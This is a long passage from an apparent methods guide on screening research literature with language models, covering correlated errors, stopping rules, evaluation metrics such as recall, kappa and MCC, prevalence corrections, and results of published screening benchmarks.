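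Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, as Huotala and colleagues point out, so they may learn the same narrow meaning of a term and make the same screening mistakes. They also read the same abstracts and the same prompt, with the same gaps. If an abstract doesn't mention the paper's safety experiment, every model is likely to exclude the paper.

Shared errors also weaken a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Screening is a different task, but the same arithmetic applies. A common formula treats *n* models whose errors all have pairwise correlation ρ as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent models. When ρ = 0.5, ten models count as 1.8, and adding more never raises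 the count above two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of models acting as judges.

Because models can make the same errors, agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. A reviewer can measure this overlap on a labelled sample, but needs to measure it separately for relevant papers, because models that often disagree about irrelevant papers may still miss the same relevant ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) allows for errors that overlap more on good cases than on bad ones, and finds that the best voting rule also depends on how common good cases are and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

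### Two passes

Large models cost much more than small ones. Huotala and colleagues paid $2.75 to screen an average of 72 records with Claude Opus 4.7, and estimate that Llama 4 Maverick would cost $0.07. For a big search, a reviewer can use a cheap model with a loose threshold to remove obviously irrelevant records, then have a better model or a person screen the rest against detailed criteria.

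A paper has to get through both passes. If the first keeps 95% of the relevant papers and the second keeps 95% of those, the review keeps about 90% of the relevant papers. Errors that both models make do less harm here than under "any include", because when the cheap model wrongly drops a paper, the better model might have dropped it too. The first pass should still have the looser threshold, since nobody rechecks its rejections.

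*SciLitBench* (2026) used people for the second pass. A high-recall system first screened 40,981 records and kept 4,165, which reduced the number people had to label by about 90%. People relabelled the 4,165 and accepted 1,767. They also read 500 of the 36,816 rejected records to estimate how many relevant papers the system had missed.

### Training a small model on the review itself

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, did this for a review of generative AI in computer science teaching. They fine-tuned a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, on 315 abstracts that people had labelled. Training took about two minutes on a powerful chip.

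Before training, the model included almost everything. After training, it found 31 of the 34 relevant papers among 8,277 further records, a recall of 91%. Because there were only 34 relevant papers, the true recall could be anywhere from about 76% to 98%. Precision was 2.7%, so people would have had to read more than 1,100 irrelevant papers along with the 31, which is still far fewer than all 8,277.

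A team starting a new review would struggle to assemble a training set like this one. Of the 315 abstracts, 121 were relevant, and another 17 relevant ones went into a test set. The researchers could choose so many relevant abstracts because people had already screened the whole collection. Only about 2% of all the records were relevant, so a team that read them at random would have to screen about 6,000 to find 121, and by then most of the work would be done. Yamoah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how few examples would be enough, and suggest using such a model as a second screener alongside a person. It might also suit a living review, where labels from the original search could train a model for the updates.

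### Active learning and when to stop

Active learning trains a model while the reviewer screens. The reviewer labels a few records, and the model ranks the rest from most to least likely to be relevant. The reviewer then labels the top record, the model updates the ranking, and the cycle repeats. The model is often a simple text classifier rather than a large language model. ASReview, a free tool, works this way. Two screeners used it independently for *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a review of software that tries to detect lies.

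Since the reviewer labels each record, the model can't wrongly exclude a paper that the reviewer has seen. Papers go missing only if the reviewer stops too early, so the method needs a stopping rule. *Autodiscover* (2026) mentions stopping when the labelling budget runs out, which is practical but doesn't show how many relevant papers remain.

Many reviewers stop screening after a fixed run of irrelevant records, such as 100 in a row. This rule is easy to apply, but it can lead them to stop too early. Papers rank higher when they resemble the ones already found, so a group of relevant papers with different vocabulary may sit near the bottom. For example, a reviewer who starts with papers on "alignment" could meet 100 irrelevant records before reaching the relevant ones on "steerability".

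A random sample of the unread records gives a firmer basis for deciding when to stop. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) cites statistical stopping criteria that Callaghan and Müller-Hansen published in 2020. For example, a reviewer who has found 95 relevant papers, has 2,000 records left and wants a recall of at least 95% can miss at most five papers. If six were missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* records contained none of them would be about (1 − *n*/2,000)⁶, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches about 790. The reviewer can therefore stop with 95% confidence after reading 790 random records and finding no relevant papers.

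The test takes much less work for a large review. If a review has found 950 relevant papers and can afford to miss 50, a sample of about 115 would be enough. Many AI safety questions have only a few dozen relevant papers, and for those the reviewer may have to read most of the remaining records to be sure.

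## Measuring a screener against human coders

A reviewer tests a screening model by having people label some of the same records and comparing the two sets of decisions. The table of right and wrong decisions is called a confusion matrix. Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, 200 of them relevant, and the model has a recall of 0.95 and a specificity (the share of irrelevant records it correctly drops) of 0.90. The model keeps 190 relevant papers, misses 10, and keeps 980 irrelevant ones.

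| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model keeps | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
| Model drops | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Most performance measures combine these four counts. In the formulas below, TP (true positives) is the number of relevant papers kept, FN (false negatives) the number of relevant papers dropped, FP (false positives) the number of irrelevant papers kept, and TN (true negatives) the number of irrelevant papers dropped. N is the total number of papers. The last column gives the scores of a useless screener that drops every paper.

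| Measure | Formula | Example | Drops everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% | 0% |
| Lost evidence | FN / (TP + FN) | 5% | 100% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 100% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 16% | undefined |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 90% | 98% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.28 | 0 |
| Work saved over sampling | (TN + FN) / N − FN / (TP + FN) | 83% | 0% |

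Accuracy ranks the useless screener above the good one because 98% of the records are irrelevant, so a screener that drops every record is nearly always right. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2026), a set of recommendations for testing language models as screeners, cites a real example from a medical review, in which one small model had an accuracy of 96% but found none of the 172 relevant papers.

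Precision depends on both the model and how common relevant papers are, so a precision figure from one review is a poor guide to the next. Huotala and colleagues tested models on a sample in which 21% of the records were relevant, compared with 12% in the full dataset, because their sampling gave extra weight to small reviews. A model with the example's recall and specificity would have a precision of 72% on that sample, 56% on the full dataset and 16% on a search in which 2% of the records were relevant.

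Work saved over sampling is the share of reading a model saves beyond what someone would save by reading the records in random order. That person would have to read 95% of the records to expect to find 95% of the relevant papers, which saves 5% of the reading. The model drops 88.3% of the records, so it saves 83.3 percentage points more. For tools that rank records, such as the *TiAb Review Plugin*, researchers calculate the figure at the point where the reader has found 95% of the relevant papers.

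### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa measures how often two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each coder handed out the same number of "relevant" labels at random. In the example, the people call 2% of the records relevant and the model keeps 11.7%. By chance they would both say "relevant" 0.2% of the time (0.02 × 0.117) and both say "irrelevant" 86.5% of the time (0.98 × 0.883), so *p*ₑ is 0.868. The observed agreement is 0.901, which gives

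κ = (0.901 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868) ≈ 0.25

The kappa of 0.25, which many readers would take for poor work, would be 0.85 with the same recall and specificity if half the records were relevant. When the great majority of records are irrelevant, chance agreement is so high that a modest number of false inclusions removes most of the possible improvement over chance.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. It takes the average share of "relevant" labels across the two coders, π, and sets

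*p*ₑ = 2π(1 − π)

The chance agreement *p*ₑ can never exceed one half, and it shrinks as one label becomes rarer. In the example, π is 0.0685, *p*ₑ is 0.128 and AC1 is 0.89. With half the records relevant, AC1 would be only slightly lower, at 0.85.

That stability makes AC1 useful for comparing coders on categories of different sizes, but it is a bad way to judge a screener. The model that drops everything is useless, yet its AC1 is 0.98. Its kappa is zero, as it should be, but kappa also makes the good screener look much worse than it is, so neither statistic can replace recall.

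Madeyski and colleagues also object to reporting kappa alongside recall and precision for the same comparison. Calculating recall means taking the human labels as correct, whereas kappa measures agreement between two coders, either of whom may be wrong. Kappa is suitable for comparing two people who screen independently, or a model with one person whose decisions nobody has checked.

### Putting a price on missed papers

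Instead of accuracy, Madeyski and colleagues recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is the ordinary correlation between the model's decisions and the human ones, with "relevant" coded as 1 and "irrelevant" as 0:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The example scores 0.37. MCC still treats a missed paper and a needless inclusion as equally bad, so Madeyski and colleagues add a weighted version. They multiply TP and FN by a weight *w*, the number of needless inclusions that would be as bad as one missed paper, and apply the same formula. With *w* = 10, the example scores 0.74.

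They recalculated the scores of nine models on a software engineering review with 9,695 records, 515 of them relevant. The table shows four of the models. Its last column, which isn't in their paper, is a weighted count of errors, FP + 10 × FN.

| Model | Relevant missed | Irrelevant kept | Accuracy | MCC | Weighted MCC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 326 | 213 | 94.4% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 3,473 |
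| GPT-4.1 mini | 226 | 331 | 94.3% | 0.48 | 0.60 | 2,591 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 1,743 | 81.7% | 0.40 | 0.72 | 2,043 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10 | 7,598 | 21.5% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 7,698 |

The model with the highest accuracy loses 63% of the relevant papers, and the one with the highest MCC loses 44%. GPT-4o has the highest weighted MCC and loses 6%. Weighted MCC also ranks it above GPT-4.1 nano, which has high recall but would leave people with almost all the papers to read. Madeyski and colleagues could compare MCC and weighted MCC in 22 reviews, and the two measures favored different models in 12 of them. In each of those 12, a weight of 6.4 or less was enough to change the choice, and the median was about 2.7. The result therefore doesn't depend on the default weight being exactly 10, although they admit they have no independent reason for that value.

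Weighted MCC is hard to interpret. Counting each relevant paper ten times has the same effect as the search returning ten times as many of them, which raises most screeners' scores when few of the records are relevant. Madeyski and colleagues suggest that a weighted score above the unweighted one signals unusually high recall, but in the table the weighted score is higher even for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which missed most of the relevant papers. The score can rank models on the same records but shouldn't be compared across reviews with different shares of relevant papers.

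The plain cost gives the same winner here, and its unit, needless reads, is easy to understand. The two measures don't always agree. In another review that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed, two cut-offs for ChatGPT had nearly equal plain costs, 175 and 177, but weighted MCCs of 0.20 and 0.33. They explain that the weighted MCC also credits the stricter cut-off for excluding more irrelevant papers. But the plain cost already counts each of those exclusions as one fewer false inclusion. A team that has agreed on a weight can simply report the plain cost next to the lost evidence.

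*LLM4SCREENLIT* also recommends that a team planning to use a model on its own review set the largest acceptable loss of evidence in advance, test the model on a random sample of that review's records, and revise the prompt or return to human screening if the loss exceeds the limit. The team should publish the full confusion matrix for every model and prompt, along with the prompts, code and data, and report how consistent the model's answers were. Where labelled records exist, it should consider comparing the model with a simpler classifier.

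Two of the recommendations keep tests from overstating a model's performance. When the model returns no usable answer, evaluators should count the record as kept, since a person will have to read it. Leaving such records out overstates how often the model reaches a decision. Evaluators who test a model on a published review should also report whether its training data could have included that review, because the model might have memorized which papers the reviewers chose.

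Few tests followed this advice. Madeyski and colleagues examined 29 papers on screening with language models. Seventeen reported accuracy, three reported the Matthews correlation coefficient and seven gave full confusion matrices. Five claimed to measure workload savings, but none of those assigned a penalty to missed papers. The 29 papers weren't a random sample, since they came from two earlier reviews and the team's own informal searches.

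### What a small check can prove

A model that finds all ten relevant papers in a test has a measured recall of 100%. But a model with a true recall of 69% would also find all ten about 2.5% of the time (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025), so the exact two-sided 95% interval for the true recall runs from about 69% to 100%.

The number of relevant papers in a test limits how well it can measure recall, however many records people label. To be 95% confident that recall is above 90%, a reviewer needs at least 29 relevant papers, and the screener must find all of them. The minimum rises to 59 papers for 95% recall and 299 for 99%. If 2% of the records are relevant, a random sample needs about 1,450 records to include 29 relevant papers and about 2,950 to include 59. Including 299 would take nearly 15,000 records, more than the whole search returned.

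Those numbers also assume that the model misses nothing. A model with a true recall of 97% would find all 59 only about 17% of the time, so a team that wants to confirm 95% recall should plan for a larger sample and a few misses.

A sample sized with a standard calculator can contain too few relevant sources to measure recall precisely. In *Accelerating Discovery* (2025), three researchers checked 368 of 8,482 sources, enough to estimate a share of around 50% to within five percentage points. The model had labelled only 11 of the 368 "Yes". Even if it had found every relevant source in the sample, a score of 11 out of 11 would be consistent with a true recall of 72%. The paper reports a "positive percent agreement" of 96%, a term that usually means recall. A model with 11 positive labels can't have a recall of 96% on the sample, so the figure presumably covers all the labels, most of which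 were "No".

Reviewers can also check a random sample of the exclusions. If they read 1,000 and find no relevant paper, the 95% upper limit on the share of relevant papers among all exclusions is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. In the example, 0.3% of the 8,830 exclusions is 26 papers. Since the screener kept 190 relevant papers, recall could be as low as 88%. The exclusions actually contain ten relevant papers, and a sample of 1,000 would miss all ten about 30% of the time.

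It is sensible to combine the two checks, because a sample of the kept records shows how many relevant papers the review has, and a sample of the exclusions puts an upper limit on the number it is likely to have lost. Checking only the papers already believed to be relevant takes less work but proves less. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* measured each workflow against 316 records verified as eligible, without settling the eligibility of every record in its collection. It called the share of the 316 that each workflow kept "operational recall", because eligible papers may exist outside that set.

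Madeyski and colleagues advise against binomial intervals like these because abstracts from one search aren't independent of each other. The objection matters when a team wants to predict performance on another topic or on next year's papers. It matters less when the team draws records at random from a fixed set and makes a claim only about that set, because the random draw justifies the interval. If people have labelled every record in the set, there is no sampling error, and an interval can only describe how the result might vary elsewhere.

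### Recall over the whole review

A review loses relevant papers at every stage. Suppose 250 relevant papers exist. A search with 80% recall returns 200 of them, the model keeps 95% of those at the abstract stage, and the full-text stage keeps 90% of what remains.

250 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 171

The review contains 171 of the 250 relevant papers, a recall of 68%, even though the screening model's own recall is 95%. A perfect abstract screener would raise the total only to 180, while raising the search's recall from 80% to 95% would bring it to about 203. In a field as scattered as AI safety, extra searching may well improve completeness more than a better screening model would.

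The multiplication works only if each figure describes the papers that reached that stage, and published recall figures don't always. Some researchers score a model against the abstracts that people sent on to full-text reading, while others score it against the studies in the finished review. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2024) used the studies in 23 finished Cochrane reviews.

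A screener can appear to lose far more papers when it is compared with people's abstract-stage decisions than with their decisions after full-text screening. Felizardo and colleagues tested ChatGPT on two software engineering reviews. With the stricter of two cut-offs, it dropped 16 and 35 papers that people had kept at the abstract stage, about a quarter in each review. According to Madeyski and colleagues, only two of the 16 and four of the 35 still counted as lost after full-text screening, presumably because people rejected the others once they had read them.

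When the *High-performance* study repeated old searches, it often found a different number of records than the original review had, partly because reviewers had used sources other than databases or described their searches inaccurately. Its recall figures cover only the papers that the repeated searches found.

### How errors distort a count

Researchers also use classifiers to estimate quantities such as the share of machine-learning papers that concern AI safety. If the true share is 2%, the estimate from the example's model would be 11.7%, almost six times too high. The model wrongly includes 10% of irrelevant papers and misses 5% of relevant ones, and these errors don't cancel because there are far more irrelevant papers.

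The distortion also makes trends look weaker. If the true share doubled from 2% to 4%, the model's figure would rise only from 11.7% to 13.4%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to undo the error with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true share. The model's "relevant" labels come from relevant papers it recognises and irrelevant papers it gets wrong:

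observed share = recall × θ + (1 − specificity)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.117 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, the true share. Lee and colleagues also show that a model overcounts any category whose true share is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − recall − specificity) and undercounts any category whose share is above it. In the example this threshold is 67%, so the model would overcount every category that covers less than two-thirds of the papers.

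The correction is exact when recall and specificity are known. In practice a team has to estimate them from labelled papers, and when a category is rare, a small error in specificity causes a large error in the corrected share. If the true specificity is 0.90, an estimate of 0.89 gives a corrected share of 0.8%, an estimate of 0.91 gives 3.1%, and an estimate of 0.88 gives a negative number. A team counting a rare category should therefore test the model mainly on irrelevant papers, though it needs relevant ones to measure lost evidence.

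Published uses of the formula, all outside literature screening, have run into these limits:

- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often recommendation systems suggested titles missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of specificity rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected shares fell below zero.
- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. The model was right on 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the formula turned any observed share below 3.2% into zero or less. That floor depends on just three mistakes.
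- In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced a difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points. The interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7, so the data couldn't show which condition scored higher.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is small. If a model barely beats guessing, the denominator is near zero, which magnifies every error in the numerator.

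Applying the formula to new papers assumes that recall and specificity have stayed the same, even if the share of relevant papers has changed. This assumption is doubtful in AI safety, because a model may recognise fewer relevant papers when researchers start using new terms for familiar problems. Recall measured on the 2024 literature would then give the wrong correction for 2026.

### Correcting estimates with a random human sample

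A team can avoid assuming constant error rates by having people label a random sample of the papers it wants to count. The crude way to use these labels is to replace the model's labels for the sampled papers and leave the rest unchanged. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares this approach with proper corrections. If people label 500 of the example's 10,000 records, 95% of the model's labels stay uncorrected, so the estimated share falls only from 11.7% to about 11.2%.

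Prediction-powered inference uses the sample to measure the model's average error and subtracts that error from the full count. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate as

θ̂ = (average prediction on the unlabelled papers) − (average of prediction minus human label on the labelled papers)

Suppose the model keeps 11.7% of the papers in the sample and people judge 2% to be relevant. The model's average error is 9.7 percentage points, and subtracting it from 11.7% gives 2%. The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, but a better model narrows the interval because its errors vary less from paper to paper.

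The basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled papers come from the same population, and that the model is independent of the labelled data. Using the same 500 labels to improve the prompt would break the second condition, because the model would make fewer errors on those papers than on the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases where the populations differ.

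Design-based supervised learning does a similar job when some papers are more likely than others to get a human label. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for social scientists who label texts and then study how the labels relate to other facts, such as an author's party. It gives each paper a corrected value:

Ỹ = ĝ + (R / π)(Y − ĝ)

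Here ĝ is the predicted chance that the paper is relevant, based on the model's label and any other known facts. Y is the human label, R is 1 if a person labelled the paper and 0 if not, and π is the probability of the paper being chosen for labelling. If a paper has no human label, the formula uses the prediction alone. If it has one, the formula adds the prediction error, Y − ĝ, divided by π to account for similar papers that nobody labelled.

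Suppose the team labels one paper in 20, and a paper the model kept has a predicted 0.16 chance of being relevant. If a person finds it relevant, its corrected value is 0.16 + 20 × 0.84, or about 17. If not, the value is 0.16 − 20 × 0.16, or about −3. These values can't be read as probabilities for single papers, but their average is an unbiased estimate of the true share of relevant papers, and the team can use them in a regression.

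Uncorrected labels can distort regression results without anyone noticing. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. An AI safety reviewer would face the same risk when testing whether company papers report deception more often than academic ones, particularly if the model makes more mistakes on one group's papers.

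The method requires the team to know each paper's chance of selection, and that chance must be above zero. Picking papers that "look odd" breaks this rule, and so does checking only the papers the model kept. All the papers must also be available when the team draws the sample, so a review that updates every month needs new labels for a sample of each batch.

These corrections remove bias, but they don't always make the model worth using. The table compares five ways to use 500 human labels to estimate the 2% share in the example. The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's random error.

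| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone, ignoring the model | 0.63 |
| Recall and specificity correction | 1.62 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.38 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.58 |
| Design-based method, 250 labels from kept papers and 250 from dropped ones | 0.33 |

Two of the corrections do worse than ignoring the model's labels, because the model's 980 false inclusions add more noise than its 190 correct ones remove. *PPI++* (2023) acknowledges this weakness in the original method and adds a setting that gives poor predictions less weight. The fourth row shows the result with that setting.

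Even then the gain is small. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between predictions and labels. For yes-or-no labels that correlation is the MCC, so the reduction in the example is about 0.37², or 14%. A screener with 95% recall can therefore spare people most of the reading but help little with estimating counts.

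The last row does better because the model's decisions guide which papers people label. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 1,170 kept papers, where about one in six is relevant, and the team gives them half of its labels. The standard error somewhat understates the uncertainty in any one sample, because a sample of 250 dropped papers will usually include no relevant ones. A careful team would add the upper limit from the previous check on exclusions.

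The model is more useful for common categories. On a set of texts about misinformation, Egami and colleagues used 100 human labels to correct the model's labels, which cut the typical error to 4.3 percentage points, from 5.0 with the human labels alone. Counting the model's labels without correction was off by 9 points. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping a model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels can also help.

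### When the human labels are wrong

All of these calculations treat the human labels as correct, but people make mistakes when screening, and a few errors can greatly change the measured recall. Suppose the people in the example wrongly mark 1% of the irrelevant records as relevant. That adds 98 papers to the 200 that are actually relevant. If the model keeps 10% of the 98, as it does with other irrelevant papers, it appears to have found 200 of 298 relevant papers, and its measured recall falls from 95% to 67%. The corrected count would also be wrong, because the human sample would put the share of relevant papers at 3% instead of 2%.

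Shared mistakes have the opposite effect and make the model look better than it is. If people overlook 20 relevant papers, including all ten that the model missed, the model appears to have found all 180 relevant papers. Shared mistakes are quite likely when abstracts barely mention the safety experiment.

Many teams ask a third person to settle the cases where two coders disagree. This removes some errors but misses every case where both coders made the same mistake. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes a procedure that also samples the agreements. The model labels everything, ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert labels a random subset of that sample. Disagreements can have a high chance of going to the expert, but agreements must have some chance too. The method uses the expert's labels to correct the coders' labels,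 then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's.

In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, combining ordinary coders' labels with an expert's reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with the expert's labels alone, as long as the ordinary labels carried useful information. Using two ordinary labels and an occasional expert decision may suit AI safety reviews, because many people can recognise an obviously irrelevant paper but few can judge one on a model's internals.

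Human coders should make their own decisions before they see the model's answer. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed coders the model's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this makes people more likely to agree with it and makes the model look more accurate.

Chew and Williams define the true label as the one the expert procedure would assign, which doesn't settle what a category should mean. If that procedure counts a paper on biased hiring software as AI safety, the corrected figures will too, and a team with a narrower definition will get a different answer from the same papers.

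## What screening tests found, 2023 to 2026

In published tests, language models have found anywhere from under a fifth of the relevant papers to all of them. Most of these tests come from medicine, and most of the rest from software engineering. The same model can do very well on one review and badly on the next, so average recall is a poor predictor of the results a new team will get.

### The first tests

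*Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening* (Sandner, Fontana and colleagues, 2025), written for a joint project of the physics laboratory CERN and the World Health Organization, reviewed the tests that had appeared by June 2024. It found 11 usable papers, all but one on medical topics, and compared 14 approaches from them. Recall ranged from 41% to 97%. The six approaches that reached 95% recall removed 48% to 79% of the records. No approach consistently reached 99%, the level that Cochrane's literature search specialists require before a tool replaces human screeners.

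Stronger models did not reliably do better. The highest recall came from an approach using Llama 2, a less advanced model than GPT-4, with a prompt that gave the review's title but none of its inclusion rules. The lowest came from GPT-4 when it had to judge each rule separately. However, the researchers set the Llama 2 cut-off for each of 128 reviews using human decisions from the other 127, and a team in a new field has no comparable set of decisions. The choice of cut-off also makes a large difference. In another of the papers, a model ranked 76,025 records by relevance, and the top half contained 96% of the relevant ones, while the top fifth contained 80%.

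Early results in software engineering were worse. Huotala and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4 found 42% of the relevant papers and GPT-3.5 found 18%, about the same as master's students.

### Twenty-three Cochrane reviews

*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (in the medical informatics journal JAMIA, 2025) shows how much a result can depend on the test set. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 23 Cochrane reviews. They first compared prompts on a balanced set of 800 relevant and irrelevant records, and had people screen for comparison.

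The models looked better than the people on this small set. The best recall was 100% for a model and 77.5% for a person, and the best precision was 92.7% for a model and 91.1% for a person. The best recall and best precision may come from different models. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is a fairer comparison because a model can't score well on it just by including everything. The best model scored 90.4% and the best person 86.5%.

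The researchers then ran the best combinations of model and prompt on the full search results, which held 119,695 records. Recall ranged from 75.6% to 100%, and precision from 0.4% to 9.6%. At that precision, someone checking the records a model selected would read about 10 to 250 for each relevant one. Precision fell because relevant papers were far rarer in the full searches than in the balanced set.

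The spread in recall is a bigger problem, because a team can't tell in advance whether the model will find all the studies for its review or miss a quarter of them. The researchers therefore recommend testing a model in the field where it will be used before letting it screen unsupervised.

The researchers also combined models with each other and with people. Sixty-six combinations missed no relevant papers, and the highest precision among them was 45.8% on the small set and 14.5% on the full searches. The combinations would have saved 38% to 99% of the reading. Some would probably miss papers in a new review, because the researchers chose them for their perfect scores.

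### Tests of later models

López-Pineda, Nouni-García and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of large language models (Llama 3 and ChatGPT-4o mini)*, tested the models on one medical review, on heart disease in women after menopause. Two people had independently screened its 1,081 records, and a third had settled their disagreements. Abstracts were missing for 97 records in the downloaded files, so the models screened the other 984, of which 80 were relevant. Llama 3 70B found 62 of the 80 at its best, and GPT-4o mini found 45. López-Pineda and colleagues call this sensitivity acceptable and stress that accuracy exceeded 90%, but a team relying on GPT-4o mini would have missed 35 relevant papers.

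*Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on reviews of infected joint replacements. Its main result is also accuracy, which approached 90%, compared with about 70% in earlier studies. Those studies covered other topics, so the comparison is weak evidence that models have improved.

Two tests from 2026 found perfect recall, but both relied on small checks. *Collaborating with large language models in literature screening for a systematic review* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 combinations of GPT model and prompt for a review of what college students know about generative AI. Two people labelled 162 of the 1,616 publications the search returned. GPT-5 with no examples in its prompt found every relevant paper in this sample, while GPT-4o-mini with examples found 93.3%, which is consistent with 14 of 15 relevant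 papers or 28 of 30. With 15 relevant papers, a perfect score is compatible with a true recall of 78%, and with 30, 88%. Part of the top score is also probably luck, because it was the best of 12.

Chochlov, English and Buckley (2026), in *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks*, used GPT-4o to screen records for a working software engineering review. They found 2,769 records by following citations, and the model kept 31. One author checked all 31 and a random sample of 69 that the model had excluded. He judged 24 of the kept papers relevant and none of the 69 excluded ones. The team reports a recall of 100%, with an interval from 86% to 100%.

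That interval is misleading, because the check covered every paper the model kept but only 69 of the 2,738 it dropped. Chochlov and colleagues calculate that up to 4.25% of the dropped papers, or 116, could be relevant, which would make recall as low as 17%. Recall is probably much higher, but the check was too small to confirm this. To establish with confidence that recall was above 90%, the check would have had to cover about 1,730 of the dropped papers and find no relevant ones.

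Huotala and colleagues ran the broadest test of recent models. Their benchmark has 34,528 records from 24 published software engineering reviews and uses the original reviewers' decisions as reference labels. Nine models screened the whole set, and 15 screened a sample of 1,726 records. The table shows nine of the 15, the first four of which are from the older group. MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient.

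| Model | Recall | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 51% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 56% | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | 59% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41% | 69% | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 57% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 60% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 67% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 75% | 0.46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 33% | 71% | 0.41 |

The eight newer models missed 59% of the relevant papers on average, and the seven older ones missed 49%. Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest MCC, but it missed more relevant papers than GPT-4o (221 versus 128), while wrongly keeping fewer irrelevant ones (about 45 versus about 220). Opus is therefore the better choice only for a team that considers missing a relevant paper less than about twice as bad as reading an irrelevant one.

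The newer models seem to be stricter rather than better at telling relevant papers from irrelevant ones. One possible reason, suggested by Sandner and colleagues, is that models apply rules written for human screeners too literally. A looser cut-off might recover some of the relevant papers they missed. Huotala and colleagues also ran most of the newer models at a low reasoning setting, although their earlier work found that raising it made little difference.

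The benchmark may explain part of the low recall. In two of its 24 reviews, every record is relevant, which no real search would produce. The data for those reviews presumably omit the papers the reviewers rejected, so the models may not have faced the same task as the reviewers. The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

### Why the results differ so much

Screening accuracy varies far more between reviews than between models. On the full benchmark, recall across all nine models was 82% for the easiest review and 15% for the hardest. On the sample, Huotala and colleagues estimated that the odds of a correct decision differed by a factor of about 1.5 between the best and worst models and by more than 500 between the best and worst reviews. The second figure partly reflects prevalence, which ranged from 1% to 100%. Recall doesn't depend on prevalence in this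 way, but it still varied more than fivefold between reviews.

Some of this variation comes from the inclusion rules. Models almost always agreed on whether a paper was in English, but they often disagreed on whether it dealt with the topic or only mentioned it in the introduction. Agreement on one such rule was 0.26 by Gwet's AC1. Almost any AI safety review would need a similar rule, since machine-learning papers often mention safety in passing.

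Clearer wording can't always fix a rule that models struggle to apply. Huotala and colleagues split one rule into a part about language and a part about whether a paper on prototypes discussed method. The models agreed completely on the first part, but agreement on the second stayed low, at 0.42. Huotala and colleagues also rewrote the rules of seven reviews, chosen because models did badly on them. The models missed an average of 88% of the relevant papers before the rewriting and 83% after it.

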